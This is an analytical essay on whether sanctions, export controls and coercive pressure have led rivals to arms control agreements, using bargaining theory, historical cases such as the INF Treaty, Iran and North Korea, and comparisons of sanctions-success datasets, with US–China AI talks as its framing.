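# Do embargoes and sanctions bring rivals to arms control? The precedents and the US–China AI talks

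## What would it mean for pressure to bring a rival to arms control?

Arms control means limits on weapons or their use that states agree on with one another. NATO's *Arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation* (2026) uses the term broadly, for mutually agreed restraints on developing, making, stockpiling, spreading, deploying or using weapons, and for agreements that let each side see more of what the other's forces are doing. Disarmament is the narrower act of getting rid of weapons, which a state can do alone. Non-proliferation means stopping or reversing the spread of weapons by any means short of military force.

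Western governments, especially the United States, have repeatedly put pressure on rivals whose weapons alarmed them. They have withheld technology, frozen money and stationed their own missiles nearby. Sometimes an agreement followed. The Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987 that abolished two classes of missile, North Korea made a nuclear deal in 2007, and Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. Washington now restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, which raises the hope that pressure will also lead to an agreement in the two countries' talks about artificial intelligence. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what pressure contributed to the earlier agreements. People who argue about this often mean different things by "pressure" and "success".

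Michael Krepon noted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) that the most widely used account of why enemies can agree on arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They argued that enemies still have interests in common. Neither wants to stumble into a war, both would like the arms competition to cost less and be less risky, and both would prefer any war to do less damage. On this view, arms control need not shrink arsenals. Henry Kissinger, writing at about the same time, wanted each side to have retaliatory forces that the other could not destroy, so that an attacker could never be confident of success.

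Rivals that share an interest in arms control may still need pressure to reach an agreement, usually because one side values the weapon more than the other does, or because both want limits but disagree about who should give up what. Governments use coercion (threats or penalties meant to change what another state does) to overcome these differences. Coercion also needs some common ground. Schelling pointed out in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that it can work only when the target would rather make the concession than suffer the harm the coercer can inflict, and the coercer would rather have the concession than inflict that harm.

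### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence means making threats so that a rival will not start something. Compellence, Schelling's term, means threatening or hurting a rival until it acts, for example by halting a programme or pulling back a weapon. *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (Pauly, 2025) counts preventing a North Korean invasion as deterrence and trying to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons as compellence. NIDS (2019), the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, likewise treats American sanctions and military threats against North Korea since the 1990s as compellence. Most pressure for arms control is compellence, since the rival usually has the weapon already or is building it.

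In 1962 the United States had to move from deterrence to compellence over Cuba. It had warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive weapons on the island, but the warning failed. As Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, the missiles could now sit there, and the next move was up to President Kennedy. He sent the navy to stop ships bound for Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle and withdraw the missiles before he would lift the blockade.

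When a state demands that a rival act, it has to settle how far the rival must go and by when. These questions hardly come up when the demand is to stay put. Schelling noted that a deadline can be too short for the target to comply, or so long that it doesn't need to. The target also has to believe that the pressure will end if it complies and won't return with a larger demand. It must believe this before it acts, whereas a state that is only deterring a rival proves its good faith every day by not attacking.

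Arms control makes this harder, because compliance is rarely a single act. A state that agrees to stop enriching uranium, for example, has to keep to that agreement. Schelling argued that for such continuing demands, the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage, or the ability to resume the pressure. But the more easily the coercer can resume it, the less the target can trust that the pressure is over.

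### Denial and sanctions

A government may ban the sale of computers to a rival for either of two purposes. One is denial, which aims to keep the rival's weapons worse than they would otherwise be, whether or not the rival ever negotiates. The other is a sanction, a penalty that the government can remove once the rival changes its policy. Pape (1997) makes a similar distinction in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*. He defines economic sanctions as lowering a country's welfare in order to change its government's political conduct. Economic warfare weakens the country's economy to reduce the military power it can produce, and a strategic embargo is a special case of economic warfare that withholds particular goods to prevent or delay improvements in weapons.

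The Western embargo of the Soviet bloc is the standard example of denial. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to coordinate what Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* calls an explicit strategy of technology denial. NATO relied on better weapons instead of trying to match the Soviet bloc in troops and conventional arms, and those weapons gave it an edge only as long as the bloc lacked the technology. This strategy did not depend on Soviet concessions, or even on talks.

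For a penalty with a condition attached, Schelling has a small, clean example. In June 1945 French forces occupied a piece of northern Italy against Allied policy and meant to annex it. President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended on those supplies completely, and the message worked. (France was an ally, and a mountain valley presumably mattered less to it than a working army. Rivals with nuclear programmes are a harder test.)

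The instrument alone does not show which purpose a government has. Schelling used prisons to illustrate the difference. A government that locks up criminals to keep them from committing more crimes measures success by how many it holds, while one that uses the threat of jail to keep people honest measures success by how few it has to jail. Similarly, denial succeeds as long as the controls stay on and the rival stays behind, whereas a sanction succeeds when the coercer can lift it.

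The purposes of sanctions and export controls can also overlap and change. Wallerstein and Snyder write that the Nixon administration partially relaxed export controls as leverage for better Soviet conduct, a practice known as linkage. After the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, CoCom's members agreed to propose no exceptions for the Soviet Union while the occupation lasted, which added something like a condition to a system of denial. Pauly remarks that it is often unclear whether a coercer means to lift sanctions or is simply using them as brute force. A target that expects the damage to continue whatever it does has no reason to concede.

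The measured success rate of sanctions also depends on this distinction. *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, by Biersteker and van Bergeijk, reports research finding that United Nations sanctions were effective 27% of the time when they aimed to constrain a target or send a signal, but only 10% of the time when they aimed to change its behaviour. Two people can judge the same case differently and both be right if one counts a weakened rival as a success and the other counts only concessions. Baldwin, a political scientist at Columbia University, has explored the possibility that much of the scholarly disagreement over sanctions arises because people are asking different questions.

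### Talks, signature, implementation, durability

Saying that pressure "worked" can mean that talks began, that the parties signed an agreement, that they carried it out, or that it lasted. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union went through every stage. In December 1979 NATO, alarmed by a new Soviet missile called the SS-20, decided to station American missiles in Western Europe and pursue negotiations at the same time. Talks in the early 1980s produced no treaty. The two governments signed one in December 1987, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles as promised, according to Brookings (2016). The treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after complaining for years that Russia had built and deployed a missile the treaty banned.

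Anderson and Nelson (2019), in *The INF Treaty*, attribute the treaty's decline largely to changes after it was signed. Other countries had built up missiles of the banned ranges, and Moscow, with American support, tried and failed in 2007 to persuade other states to accept the same limits. Washington and Moscow also no longer shared the Cold War understanding of what arms control was for, and the treaty was too rigid to adapt. Whatever led the Soviet Union to sign in 1987 was not enough to keep Russia in the treaty thirty years later.

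Pressure can therefore start talks without producing anything durable, because each stage requires more of both sides than the last. Agreeing to talk commits a government to little, and it may do so to buy time, divide the coalition against it, or find out what the other side would offer. Signing requires terms that both sides prefer to no deal at the time. Implementation exposes each side to the risk that the other will take the benefits and stop complying. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, for instance, the United States promised North Korea nuclear power reactors as part of a deal to end North Korean production of plutonium for weapons. Pauly writes that some blame the deal's failure on slow American progress with the reactors, but adds that North Korea cheated anyway.

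An agreement lasts only if both sides still prefer it after leaders, technology and the balance of power have changed. Pressure might help to start talks without making an agreement more likely to last. It could even make one less likely to last, if the target signs only because it is desperate and then recovers once the pressure has gone.

A treaty can also remain in force after it is no longer being fully implemented. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, stayed in force until it expired on 5 February 2026, but three years earlier NATO governments were complaining that Russia had failed to meet its obligations, including those on inspections.

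### Four explanations

When an agreement does follow pressure, the obvious explanation is that the target gave in because it judged that the pressure was doing it more harm than the weapon was worth.

The coercer may have made concessions too. In August 2013 the United States offered to let Iran keep a limited capacity to enrich uranium, and Pauly credits the offer with speeding up the back-channel negotiations that led to the 2015 deal. If an agreement becomes possible only when the coercer demands less, sanctions alone don't explain it, though they may still have helped to shape its terms.

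Or the target may have changed its mind about what it wanted, under the influence of a new leader or new ideas. Risse-Kappen argues in *Ideas do not float freely* that neither of the standard theories of how the Cold War ended, realist or liberal, can explain why Soviet foreign policy took the new direction it did. In other cases too, hardship can push a government to change course without determining which course it takes.

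Alternatively, both sides may have feared the same danger and would have wanted an agreement even without pressure. *The Future of Arms Control*, an early article in the field, described even preparations for war as a non-zero-sum game, in which potential enemies can both gain by accommodating each other. Hotlines and advance notice of missile tests are modest examples. Pauly regards them as exchanges that benefit everyone on the Korean peninsula, so neither side has to force the other to agree to them.

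All of these can be true at once. The American missiles in Europe put pressure on the Soviet Union, and the United States made a concession when it agreed to scrap them. So it helps to ask, for each factor, whether the deal would have happened without it.

### Why the order of events proves little

Pressure preceded a great many agreements, partly because it preceded nearly everything else too. The CoCom embargo lasted from 1949 to 1994. During that time the superpowers signed two agreements on missiles and missile defences in 1972, another in 1979 that the American Senate never ratified, the INF Treaty in 1987 and a treaty on strategic arms in 1991. They also went through long stretches with no agreement. Because the embargo was in place throughout, it cannot by itself explain why the agreements came when they did.

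Biersteker and van Bergeijk stress that sanctions almost always run alongside negotiations, threats, covert operations or the use of force. Pape re-examined 40 cases that earlier researchers had counted as successes for sanctions and concluded that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of them. One event can also cause both the pressure and the talks. For example, a missile test may bring sanctions within weeks and also frighten both sides enough to negotiate.

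Anyone who studies only imposed sanctions will also make the opposite error and miss some successes, because a state that yields to a threat is never sanctioned. Biersteker and van Bergeijk hold that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them.

Several kinds of evidence do better than bare sequence, though none is conclusive:

- Timing. If pressure caused a concession, the target's position should shift fairly soon after the pressure tightens, or after the coercer offers relief. About 40% of the successes in changing behaviour that Biersteker and van Bergeijk count came in the first year of sanctions, while some 60% of the failures had run for more than three years. A concession in year ten calls for some further explanation.
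- Archives. What leaders told each other in private is worth more than what they wrote afterwards, since officials of the coercing state like to credit the pressure and officials of the target like to deny it. Historians have a good many such records for the Soviet Union and far fewer for Iran, North Korea or China.
- What the target asked for. A government that keeps raising its frozen money in negotiations probably cares about the money, although it may be using the grievance to stall. If it asks mainly for security guarantees, the financial pressure was probably not its chief worry.
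- Comparison with periods of less pressure, or of the same pressure and a different result.

Brookings makes this last kind of comparison when it asks why an INF treaty was possible in 1985–87 but not in 1981–83. The contrast weakens any explanation based on something equally present in both periods, such as the existence of the embargo. It doesn't show which remaining explanation is right, because between the two periods American missiles arrived in Europe and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In an earlier case, Congress eased American export law in 1969 and the agreements of 1972 followed, which counts against the view that only a tight embargo produces results. But concluding that the easing produced those agreements would also mistake sequence for cause.

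### The cases

| Case | Dates | What the coercer demanded | Instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bloc, technology embargo | 1949–1994 | Often nothing specific; at times better conduct, such as leaving Afghanistan | Joint export controls through CoCom |
| Soviet Union, missiles in Europe | 1979–1987 | Limits on intermediate-range missiles, later their removal | American missiles in Western Europe, together with an offer of talks |
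| China, weapons exports | 1990s | An end to certain missile and nuclear exports | American sanctions |
| North Korea, money in Macau | Up to 2007 | Steps towards giving up its nuclear programme | Freezing of North Korean funds in Macau |
| Iran, before the nuclear deal | Up to 2015 | Limits on its nuclear programme | American, European and United Nations sanctions |
| North Korea, "maximum pressure" | 2017–2019 | Surrender of its nuclear weapons | Sanctions and military threats, later offers of aid and investment |
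| Iran, after the United States left the deal | Since 2018 | A new deal on stricter terms | Chiefly reimposed American sanctions |

Only the dispute over missiles in Europe ended with both sides giving up weapons of the kind they were arguing about. The United States wanted Iran, North Korea and China to limit their programmes or exports, and it offered mostly economic benefits in return. An agreement with Beijing on AI would presumably bind both countries, so the INF Treaty is the closer precedent for the bargain, even though the American means of pressure, control over chip sales, looks much more like CoCom.

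## When should pressure produce a deal, according to bargaining theory?

Schelling argued that a coercive threat must include a promise that the target can avoid the harm by complying. Officials sometimes leave the promise out. When a senior Bush administration official was asked in 2003 what Iran should learn from the invasion of Iraq, the official replied, "Take a number." Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, cites this as a threat without a promise, since Iran could not tell how to avoid punishment.

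The American political scientist Alexander George asked what else a coercer needs. In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, published with colleagues in 1971 and revised with William Simons in 1994, he compared American attempts at coercion, including those over Cuba and Vietnam. He listed conditions that favour success, including a clear objective, strong leadership, support at home and abroad, and clear terms of settlement. He gave most weight to three beliefs held by the target: that the coercer cares more about the issue than it does, that time is short, and that refusal will bring an escalation it can't accept. A coercer can make the first belief more likely by asking for less or offering something in return.

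George's list is useful for examining a case, but it doesn't show how much of one condition makes up for a lack of another. It also suits military crises better than sanctions, which usually hurt slowly and so create little urgency.

### Why a deal should exist at all

James Fearon, another American political scientist, asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why governments ever fight, given that war harms both sides and they could avoid the harm by agreeing beforehand on the result they expect. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, applies the same reasoning to threats. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. The coercer would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would do damage worth *C* to the coercer and *T* to the target. The coercer therefore expects *p* − *C* from fighting, and the target expects 1 − *p* − *T*. Any deal that gives the coercer a share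 between *p* − *C* and *p* + *T* is better for both than war. If *p* is 0.5, *C* is 0.1 and *T* is 0.3, this bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.8. A coercer that knew all these numbers would demand 0.8, and the target would accept.

By this reasoning, pressure should always produce a deal, so the theory has to explain why it sometimes doesn't. Fearon gave two main explanations. The first is private information. Each side knows its own strength and determination better than the other does, and has good reason to exaggerate them. The second is commitment problems. Some deals that both sides prefer now would give one of them an incentive to break its word later.

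Arms control is especially prone to commitment problems because what a state gives up is a source of its strength. When Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it also handed over its border fortifications, as Pauly points out, and was then much less able to resist the next demand. A government that dismantles a weapon runs a similar risk.

### When compliance pays

For sanctions, a simpler calculation shows the target's choice. Let

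- *v* be the value the target places on the capability that the coercer wants it to give up;
- *s* be what the sanctions cost the target;
- *b* be any reward for complying;
- *q* be the chance that the sanctions continue even if the target complies.

A target that refuses keeps the capability and bears the sanctions, which leaves it with *v* − *s*. A target that complies gets the reward but may still face the sanctions, which leaves it with *b* − *qs*. It does better by complying when *b* − *qs* is greater than *v* − *s*, or, after rearranging, when

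*b* + (1 − *q*)*s* > *v*

On the left are the reward and the part of the sanctions that the target expects compliance to remove. On the right is what it gives up. Suppose the capability is worth 6:

| Sanctions (*s*) | Chance they continue anyway (*q*) | Reward (*b*) | Gain from complying | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 8 | Complies |
| 15 | 0.7 | 0 | 4.5 | Refuses |
| 15 | 0.7 | 2 | 6.5 | Complies |

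In the second row, the coercer raises sanctions by half but loses the deal because the target now doubts that they will ever end. At that level of doubt, each further unit of sanctions adds only 0.3 to the gain from complying, so the coercer would have to raise sanctions above 20 to get a deal through sanctions alone. It could instead leave them at 15 and lower *q* below 0.6.

These numbers are invented, but they show that heavier sanctions *can* do worse than lighter ones. Whether they do depends on how fast the target's doubts grow. If *q* had risen only to 0.4, the heavier sanctions would have produced a gain of 9 and made compliance more attractive.

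The total in the third row also holds only if the target is sure of getting its reward. A government that doubts a promise to lift sanctions will probably doubt a promise of aid or reactors too. If it gave both promises a 30% chance of being kept, the reward of 2 would be worth only 0.6 and the total would be 5.1, so it would refuse. A reward therefore helps most when the coercer delivers it early.

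### Why a stronger threat can weaken the promise

In the example, *q* rises with *s*. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a coercer's threat more credible also make its promise to stop less credible. American officials seem to think much more about making threats credible than about making promises credible. Pauly counted on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances in the US National Security Strategy documents issued since 1987.

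The target may suspect that the coercer was never sincere. Japan kept sending diplomats to negotiate with the United States in 1941 after it had decided on war. A coercer may also want to punish a target that has already given way, as a warning to others. In 1975, Cambodia seized the crew of the American ship *Mayaguez*, and Henry Kissinger pressed for air strikes even after the United States had secured their release.

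But a target that concedes to a sincere coercer may still be punished, and Pauly describes three ways this can happen. The coercer may have attached the same punishment to several demands, so a target that meets one is still punished over the rest. The coercer's partners may want more than it does and continue the punishment after it stops. Or the concession may reveal something new, such as a secret laboratory, that makes the coercer angrier or more ambitious.

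For sanctions, the trouble with partners seems the most serious. A president who wants severe sanctions needs votes in Congress and cooperation from allies, and each may then have a say in when the sanctions end. The coalition that makes *s* large can therefore make *q* large too. In 2017, for example, Congress passed a law that restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia for interfering in the 2016 election.

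To address these causes, Pauly suggests that the coercer tie each penalty to a separate demand, show that it controls the people who might wreck a deal, and tell the target what the coercer already knows, so that the target gives away nothing new by confessing.

To test the argument, Pauly looked at attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes by threatening sanctions or force. He counted 21 attempts against 14 states, and 15 of the attempts produced some concession. He counted even a cancelled purchase or the admission of inspectors as a concession, and he doesn't treat the total as evidence for his theory. His evidence comes from case studies of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. He used archives, recordings and interviews to judge how credible the target found the threats and the assurances each time it reconsidered its position. If threats were enough, concessions should have followed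 when the threats became more credible. If assurance was also necessary, the target should have held out until it believed it could escape punishment by conceding.

In South Africa's case, the leaders of the apartheid government thought that yielding on nuclear weapons would bring no relief, because they would still face sanctions over apartheid. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." Libya is the most interesting of these three, because people often credit its decision in 2003 to fear after the invasion of Iraq. Pauly finds that the invasion made Muammar Qaddafi more suspicious that the United States and Britain meant to disarm him and attack anyway. He asked for assurances, and the two governments kept potential spoilers out of the talks and showed him intelligence they already had about his programme. (They did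 help to topple him eight years later, which can't have made such assurances easier to believe.)

This is good evidence that targets worry about unconditional punishment, but weaker evidence that assurance is always necessary. Scoring what a leader believed takes a lot of judgement, and the Libyan case relies heavily on accounts from American and British participants, who may overrate their own diplomacy. And by Pauly's own account, Iran partly retreated in 2003 under severe military threat, without any attempt at assurance. The inequality allows for this, because if *s* is very large, even a small chance of escaping it may be worth a concession.

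Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro studied this question with an experiment in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. They argue that power makes a state more willing to fight, which strengthens its threats but weakens its assurances, because it can easily come back with another demand. A strong coercer therefore needs a reputation for restraint, which it earns by leaving alone those who have complied.

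In March 2018, researchers gave a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans a story set in 2025. In the story, China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu (or Senkaku) Islands, which Japan administers, and threatens to harass American forces in the region if it refuses. The researchers randomly varied which of the two countries had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had later demanded more. Respondents then rated how likely China was to act if the United States refused, how likely it was to contest the American presence even if the United States gave way, and how firmly the United States should resist.

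On five-point scales, Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.4 points and lowered belief in the assurance by about 0.2. China's having kept the deal with Vietnam raised belief in the assurance by about a third of a point, left belief in the threat roughly unchanged, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

In the experiment, power made the coercer's threat more believable and its assurance less so, but overall it made people more willing to concede. Cebul and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the typical respondent initially thought the threat had about an even chance of being real, so power could still make it much more convincing. If everyone already believed a coercer's threats, power would add less to their credibility and might do more to weaken its assurances. This plausibly applies to the United States, but Cebul and colleagues did not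 test it.

Random assignment makes this good evidence about what changes people's beliefs, but ordinary Americans reading a story are very different from a government under sanctions. The assurance question was also about whether China would keep pushing after a concession, which is closer to the fear of new demands than to the fear that existing sanctions will remain.

### What the inequality leaves out

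The coercer doesn't know *v*, and the target has an incentive to overstate it. Sechser uses the model of war described above to work out what a coercer should do under this kind of uncertainty. Suppose that the target may be weak, with war costs of 0.3, or tough, with war costs of 0.1, and that *p* is 0.5 and the coercer's own cost is 0.1. Either type will accept a demand for 0.6, but only a weak one will accept 0.8. If the chance that the target is tough is below 50%, the coercer does better on average by demanding 0.8, so it can reason correctly and still be refused.

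Greater power makes this gamble more attractive. If *p* rises to 0.6, the coercer's cost falls to 0.05, and the target's possible costs rise by a fifth, then the coercer should risk the bigger demand whenever the chance of a tough target is below about 59%. This is Sechser's first explanation of why powerful coercers often meet refusal. Their power makes it worth risking a demand that the target may reject. His example is the Soviet Union's attempt to get territory from Finland in 1939. Stalin could have settled for Finnish counteroffers, but he expected an easy victory and held out for more. Perhaps 127,000 Soviets died in the war that followed, although Finland ceded more than he had first demanded.

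The same model implies, oddly, that coercion is more likely to succeed against a target with a reputation for toughness, because the coercer lowers its demand in advance. A signed agreement may therefore show that the coercer asked for little, so when reading the precedents, what the parties agreed to matters as much as whether they signed.

The inequality also assumes that the dispute is the last one. Most targets expect another, and may refuse now to get a better offer later. In Sechser's two-round version, a weak target has a reason to resist so that it appears tough. In the first example, if a possible second dispute counts half as much as the present one, the largest demand a weak target will accept falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

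To add this fear to the inequality, let *f* be what the target expects to lose from further demands prompted by its concession. The target then complies only if *b* + (1 − *q*)*s* is greater than *v* + *f*. In the first row of the table, the gain from complying was 8 and the capability was worth 6, so an expected loss of 2 from further demands would stop the deal, even though the target has little doubt that the present sanctions will end.

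Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that coercers could make up for this by offering side payments or demanding less, but that strong ones tend to offer too little because they underestimate how much their targets fear for their reputations. There is some statistical support for the idea that targets resist because they expect future challenges. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, found in data on more than 200 threats that coercers succeeded more often when they were less able to start another confrontation. Such coercers may also differ in other ways, including how much they demand, so the result doesn't prove this explanation.

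In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Daniel Drezner argued that governments are most eager to sanction their adversaries but get the least from them. An adversary expects future conflict with the coercer, so it worries about looking weak and about any deal that helps the coercer more than it helps the adversary. Allies worry less about these things and would concede more, but governments are more reluctant to sanction them. Drezner didn't claim that adversaries concede nothing, but his argument is still discouraging for arms control, because the states whose weapons are most worth limiting are usually adversaries.

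Targets can exaggerate this danger. Treisman (2004) argues that giving way selectively often seems to work better than fighting to demonstrate resolve. In his two cases, selective appeasement apparently slowed the break-up of the British Empire, while Habsburg Spain hastened its decline by defending its reputation whatever the losses. But a target has to decide whether to concede before it knows which kind of coercer it faces, and a government that has just watched another one concede and fall may not want to take that risk.

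The inequality also leaves out domestic politics. It treats the target as one person, but the people who decide may not be the people who suffer. Sanctions that impoverish the public may do a ruler little harm, or a great deal if they hit the businesses and officials he depends on. The capability may be worth far more to the ruler than to the country if he needs it to stay in power. In such cases *v* and *s* have to measure what matters to the decision-makers, which may have little to do with the country's economic losses.

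A fuller model would also let the coercer choose whether to continue sanctions, because targets sometimes respond by making them more costly or dangerous to maintain.

### Do assurances matter if the threat is weak?

Scholars of coercion concentrated on threats because a target that thinks the coercer is bluffing, or that can bear the punishment, does not need a promise that the punishment will stop.

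This is right as far as it goes. The simple inequality assumes that sanctions certainly continue if the target refuses. Replace that certainty with a chance *r* and the condition becomes

*b* + (*r* − *q*)*s* > *v*

With sanctions of only 5 and no reward, a target that values its capability at 6 refuses even if it fully trusts the coercer. With sanctions of 10 and a *q* of 0.2, it complies if it is sure the sanctions will last. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the coercer will abandon them, its gain from complying falls to 3 and it refuses. A coercer in that position should strengthen its threat first.

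The objection gets weaker as the threatened sanctions get heavier. Cutting *q* by 0.1 is worth 0.5 when sanctions cost 5, and 1.5 when they cost 15. Assurance therefore matters most under heavy pressure, which is also when it is hardest to give, if Pauly is right. Under the new condition, a credible threat isn't enough, because the target responds to the difference between *r* and *q*. A coercer that is certain to punish whether or not the target complies has no more influence than one that never punishes.

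According to Pauly, the assumption that a coercer will keep its promise to stop once it gets what it wanted, because punishing hurts it too, comes from the bargaining model of war. This is reasonable for a single government deciding whether to start bombing, but much less convincing for sanctions, which stay in force until someone removes them. Removing them may require a vote in a legislature that dislikes the target for many other reasons.

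### The conditions in testable form

Nobody can observe *v* directly, so an analyst could make the inequality fit any refusal by deciding afterwards that the target must have valued its weapons very highly. A fair test needs evidence of what the target's leaders believed before they decided, or at least evidence that doesn't depend on the outcome.

With that restriction, leverage, resolve and reassurance become claims that a historical record can support or contradict:

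| Condition | In the model | If it helped to produce the deal, the record should show that | It would count against this if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | *b* + *s* is greater than *v* | The target's leaders valued relief and any reward more than the capability, and the coercer was able to provide them | They had found ways round the sanctions, or gave up something they no longer wanted |
| Resolve | *r* is close to 1 | The coercer kept up the pressure at some cost to itself, and the leaders didn't expect to outlast it | They conceded although they expected the pressure to collapse soon |
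| Reassurance | *q* is well below *r* | The leaders came to expect relief, and conceded soon afterwards | They conceded while still expecting the sanctions to continue whatever they did |

All three conditions must hold at once, since heavy sanctions achieve little if the target expects to outlast them or expects them never to be lifted. If all three clearly held and the target still refused, that would count against the theory, unless there was also evidence that its leaders feared further demands.

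## How often do economic sanctions win concessions?

Judging leverage, resolve and reassurance requires detailed records of individual cases. Several groups of researchers have instead counted outcomes across hundreds of cases, and they report sanctions success rates ranging from under 5% to 56%.

The most influential count is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which starts with the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War. Pape checked its second edition, from 1990. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) presents a dataset called TIES, which includes threats that the coercer never carried out. The largest collection is the Global Sanctions Data Base, whose fourth release has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025). The New York Times (2022) reported success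 rates that two of the database's compilers had calculated from an earlier release.

| Count | Sample | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 observations from 174 case studies, 1914–2000 | The coercer got at least part of what it wanted, and sanctions made at least a modest contribution | 34% |
| Pape | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | The target conceded a significant part of the demand, and nothing else explains this better | 4% (5 cases) |
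| Morgan and colleagues, strict rule | 1,412 threats and impositions, 1945–2005 | The target gave way partly or completely | 27%, or 38% of cases with a known outcome |
| Morgan and colleagues, looser rule | The same | The target gave way, or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 41%, or 56% of cases with a known outcome |
| Global Sanctions Data Base, as reported by The New York Times | Imposed sanctions only | The coercer at least partly achieved a stated goal | About 50% (about 35% for complete success) |

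### What counts as success

Hufbauer and colleagues score each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the coercer got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the two scores and count a product of 9 or more as a success. Both scores must therefore be at least 3, because a complete victory (4) with a minor contribution from sanctions (2) makes only 8. But a 9 can mean that sanctions contributed only modestly to a goal the coercer partly achieved. Hufbauer calls these standards "tolerant" in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*.

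Pape's are much stricter. Besides the 18 claimed successes that he put down to force, he rejected eight because the target made no meaningful concession and six because they were commercial disputes, mostly over compensation for seized property. He judged three indeterminate. In the five that he accepted:

- the Soviet Union released six British prisoners (1933);
- South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, which can yield plutonium for weapons (1975–76);
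- Canada agreed not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem (1979);
- El Salvador agreed to keep three convicted murderers in prison (1987);
- Nepal, after India partly closed the border, agreed not to buy weapons from China (1989–90).

Pape also thinks that 30 of the 115 cases don't belong in the data, and without them the rate is 6%.

His figure is probably too low. He re-examined the 40 claimed successes but not the 75 claimed failures, so his corrections could only lower the number of successes. He also credited force when a concession came soon after a military threat and long after the sanctions began, unless the target's leaders said otherwise at the time. This is reasonable for his question of whether sanctions can achieve political goals on their own, but he set aside whether they make force more effective.

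### Rhodesia under two rules

Britain and the United Nations imposed sanctions on Rhodesia from 1965, after its white minority government declared independence. White rule ended in 1979, and Hufbauer and colleagues counted the case as a success. If they gave it a 4 for the result and a 3 for the contribution of sanctions, its overall score would be 12, the product of the two.

Pape agrees that the Rhodesian government gave way and that the sanctions came first, but he thinks a guerrilla war explains the outcome better. For ten years the government easily contained the guerrillas, and sanctions had little effect on the economy. From the mid-1970s the guerrillas could operate from Mozambique and received more Soviet and Chinese military aid, and the government soon had to seek terms. Nobody disputes what Rhodesia conceded, but Pape's explanation would lower Hufbauer's second mark from 3 to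 2, which reduces the product from 12 to 8 and changes the case from a success to a failure.

I don't think either verdict is obviously right.

 

Pape's own table puts Rhodesia's loss at 13% of gross national product, a large figure for sanctions that supposedly had little effect, though much of the loss may have come after the war intensified. The loss presumably made the war harder to pay for, which Pape would call successful economic warfare rather than successful coercion. The TIES coders recorded whether the target gave way after sanctions, not why, so Rhodesia would probably count as a success under their strict rule.

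### Which disputes, and who judges

Nearly half of the TIES cases (672 of 1,412) are purely about trade. Pape would exclude these, because a government in a trade dispute picks whichever course makes it richer, whereas a government under political sanctions has to decide whether its goal is worth the economic loss. Even the political cases can be very different from arms control disputes. Of the 186 that began in 2000–2005, 71 were American threats meant to make members of the International Criminal Court sign treaties exempting Americans from prosecution.

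The size of the demand matters too. Hufbauer and colleagues report success in 51% of cases with modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, against 31% for regime change, 31% for impairing a country's military potential, 30% for other major policy changes and 21% for stopping minor military adventures. This fits the theory, since a smaller demand means a smaller *v*. But in the 1990 edition, the success rate for modest goals was 33%, about the same as the average. That category shrank from 51 entries to 43 between the two editions while the whole dataset grew from 120 to 204, so the researchers must have moved some cases out of it. The gap therefore depends partly on which goals they consider modest. In 1990 they gave nuclear non-proliferation as an example of a modest goal.

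The looser TIES rule is arguably better for arms control. Morgan and colleagues point out that a negotiated settlement implies some concession by the coercer, and a treaty that limits both sides is such a settlement. The strict rule would exclude it. But the looser rule also counts settlements in which the coercer gave up most of what it wanted.

People who rate the outcomes of sanctions disagree even when they apply the same rule. TIES coders scored how well each side did on a ten-point scale, and one might give the coercer 8 and the target 6 where another gave them 4 and 3. They usually agreed, however, on which side had done better. The Global Sanctions Data Base draws on official statements about whether a goal was achieved, and governments that imposed sanctions have a stake in how the outcome is judged. Two of its compilers told The New York Times that measuring goals and outcomes is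 always partly subjective.

### Threats that work before sanctions begin

States that yield to a threat escape sanctions, so those that do face sanctions are likely to be unusually stubborn or unusually doubtful that the state threatening them is serious. Because of this selection effect, looking only at imposed sanctions understates how well the overall policy of threatening and imposing them works.

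TIES partly corrects this. Of its 576 successes under the looser rule, 262 came at the threat stage. The success rate for threats lies somewhere between 19% and 46%, depending on how many of the 845 cases of imposed sanctions began with a threat that failed. If none did, threats succeeded in 262 of the 567 cases that never got beyond threats, or 46%. If all did, threats succeeded in 262 of 1,412 cases, or 19%. Imposed sanctions succeeded in 314 of 845 cases, or 37%, so these totals can't confirm Biersteker and van Bergeijk's view that threats work better than sanctions.

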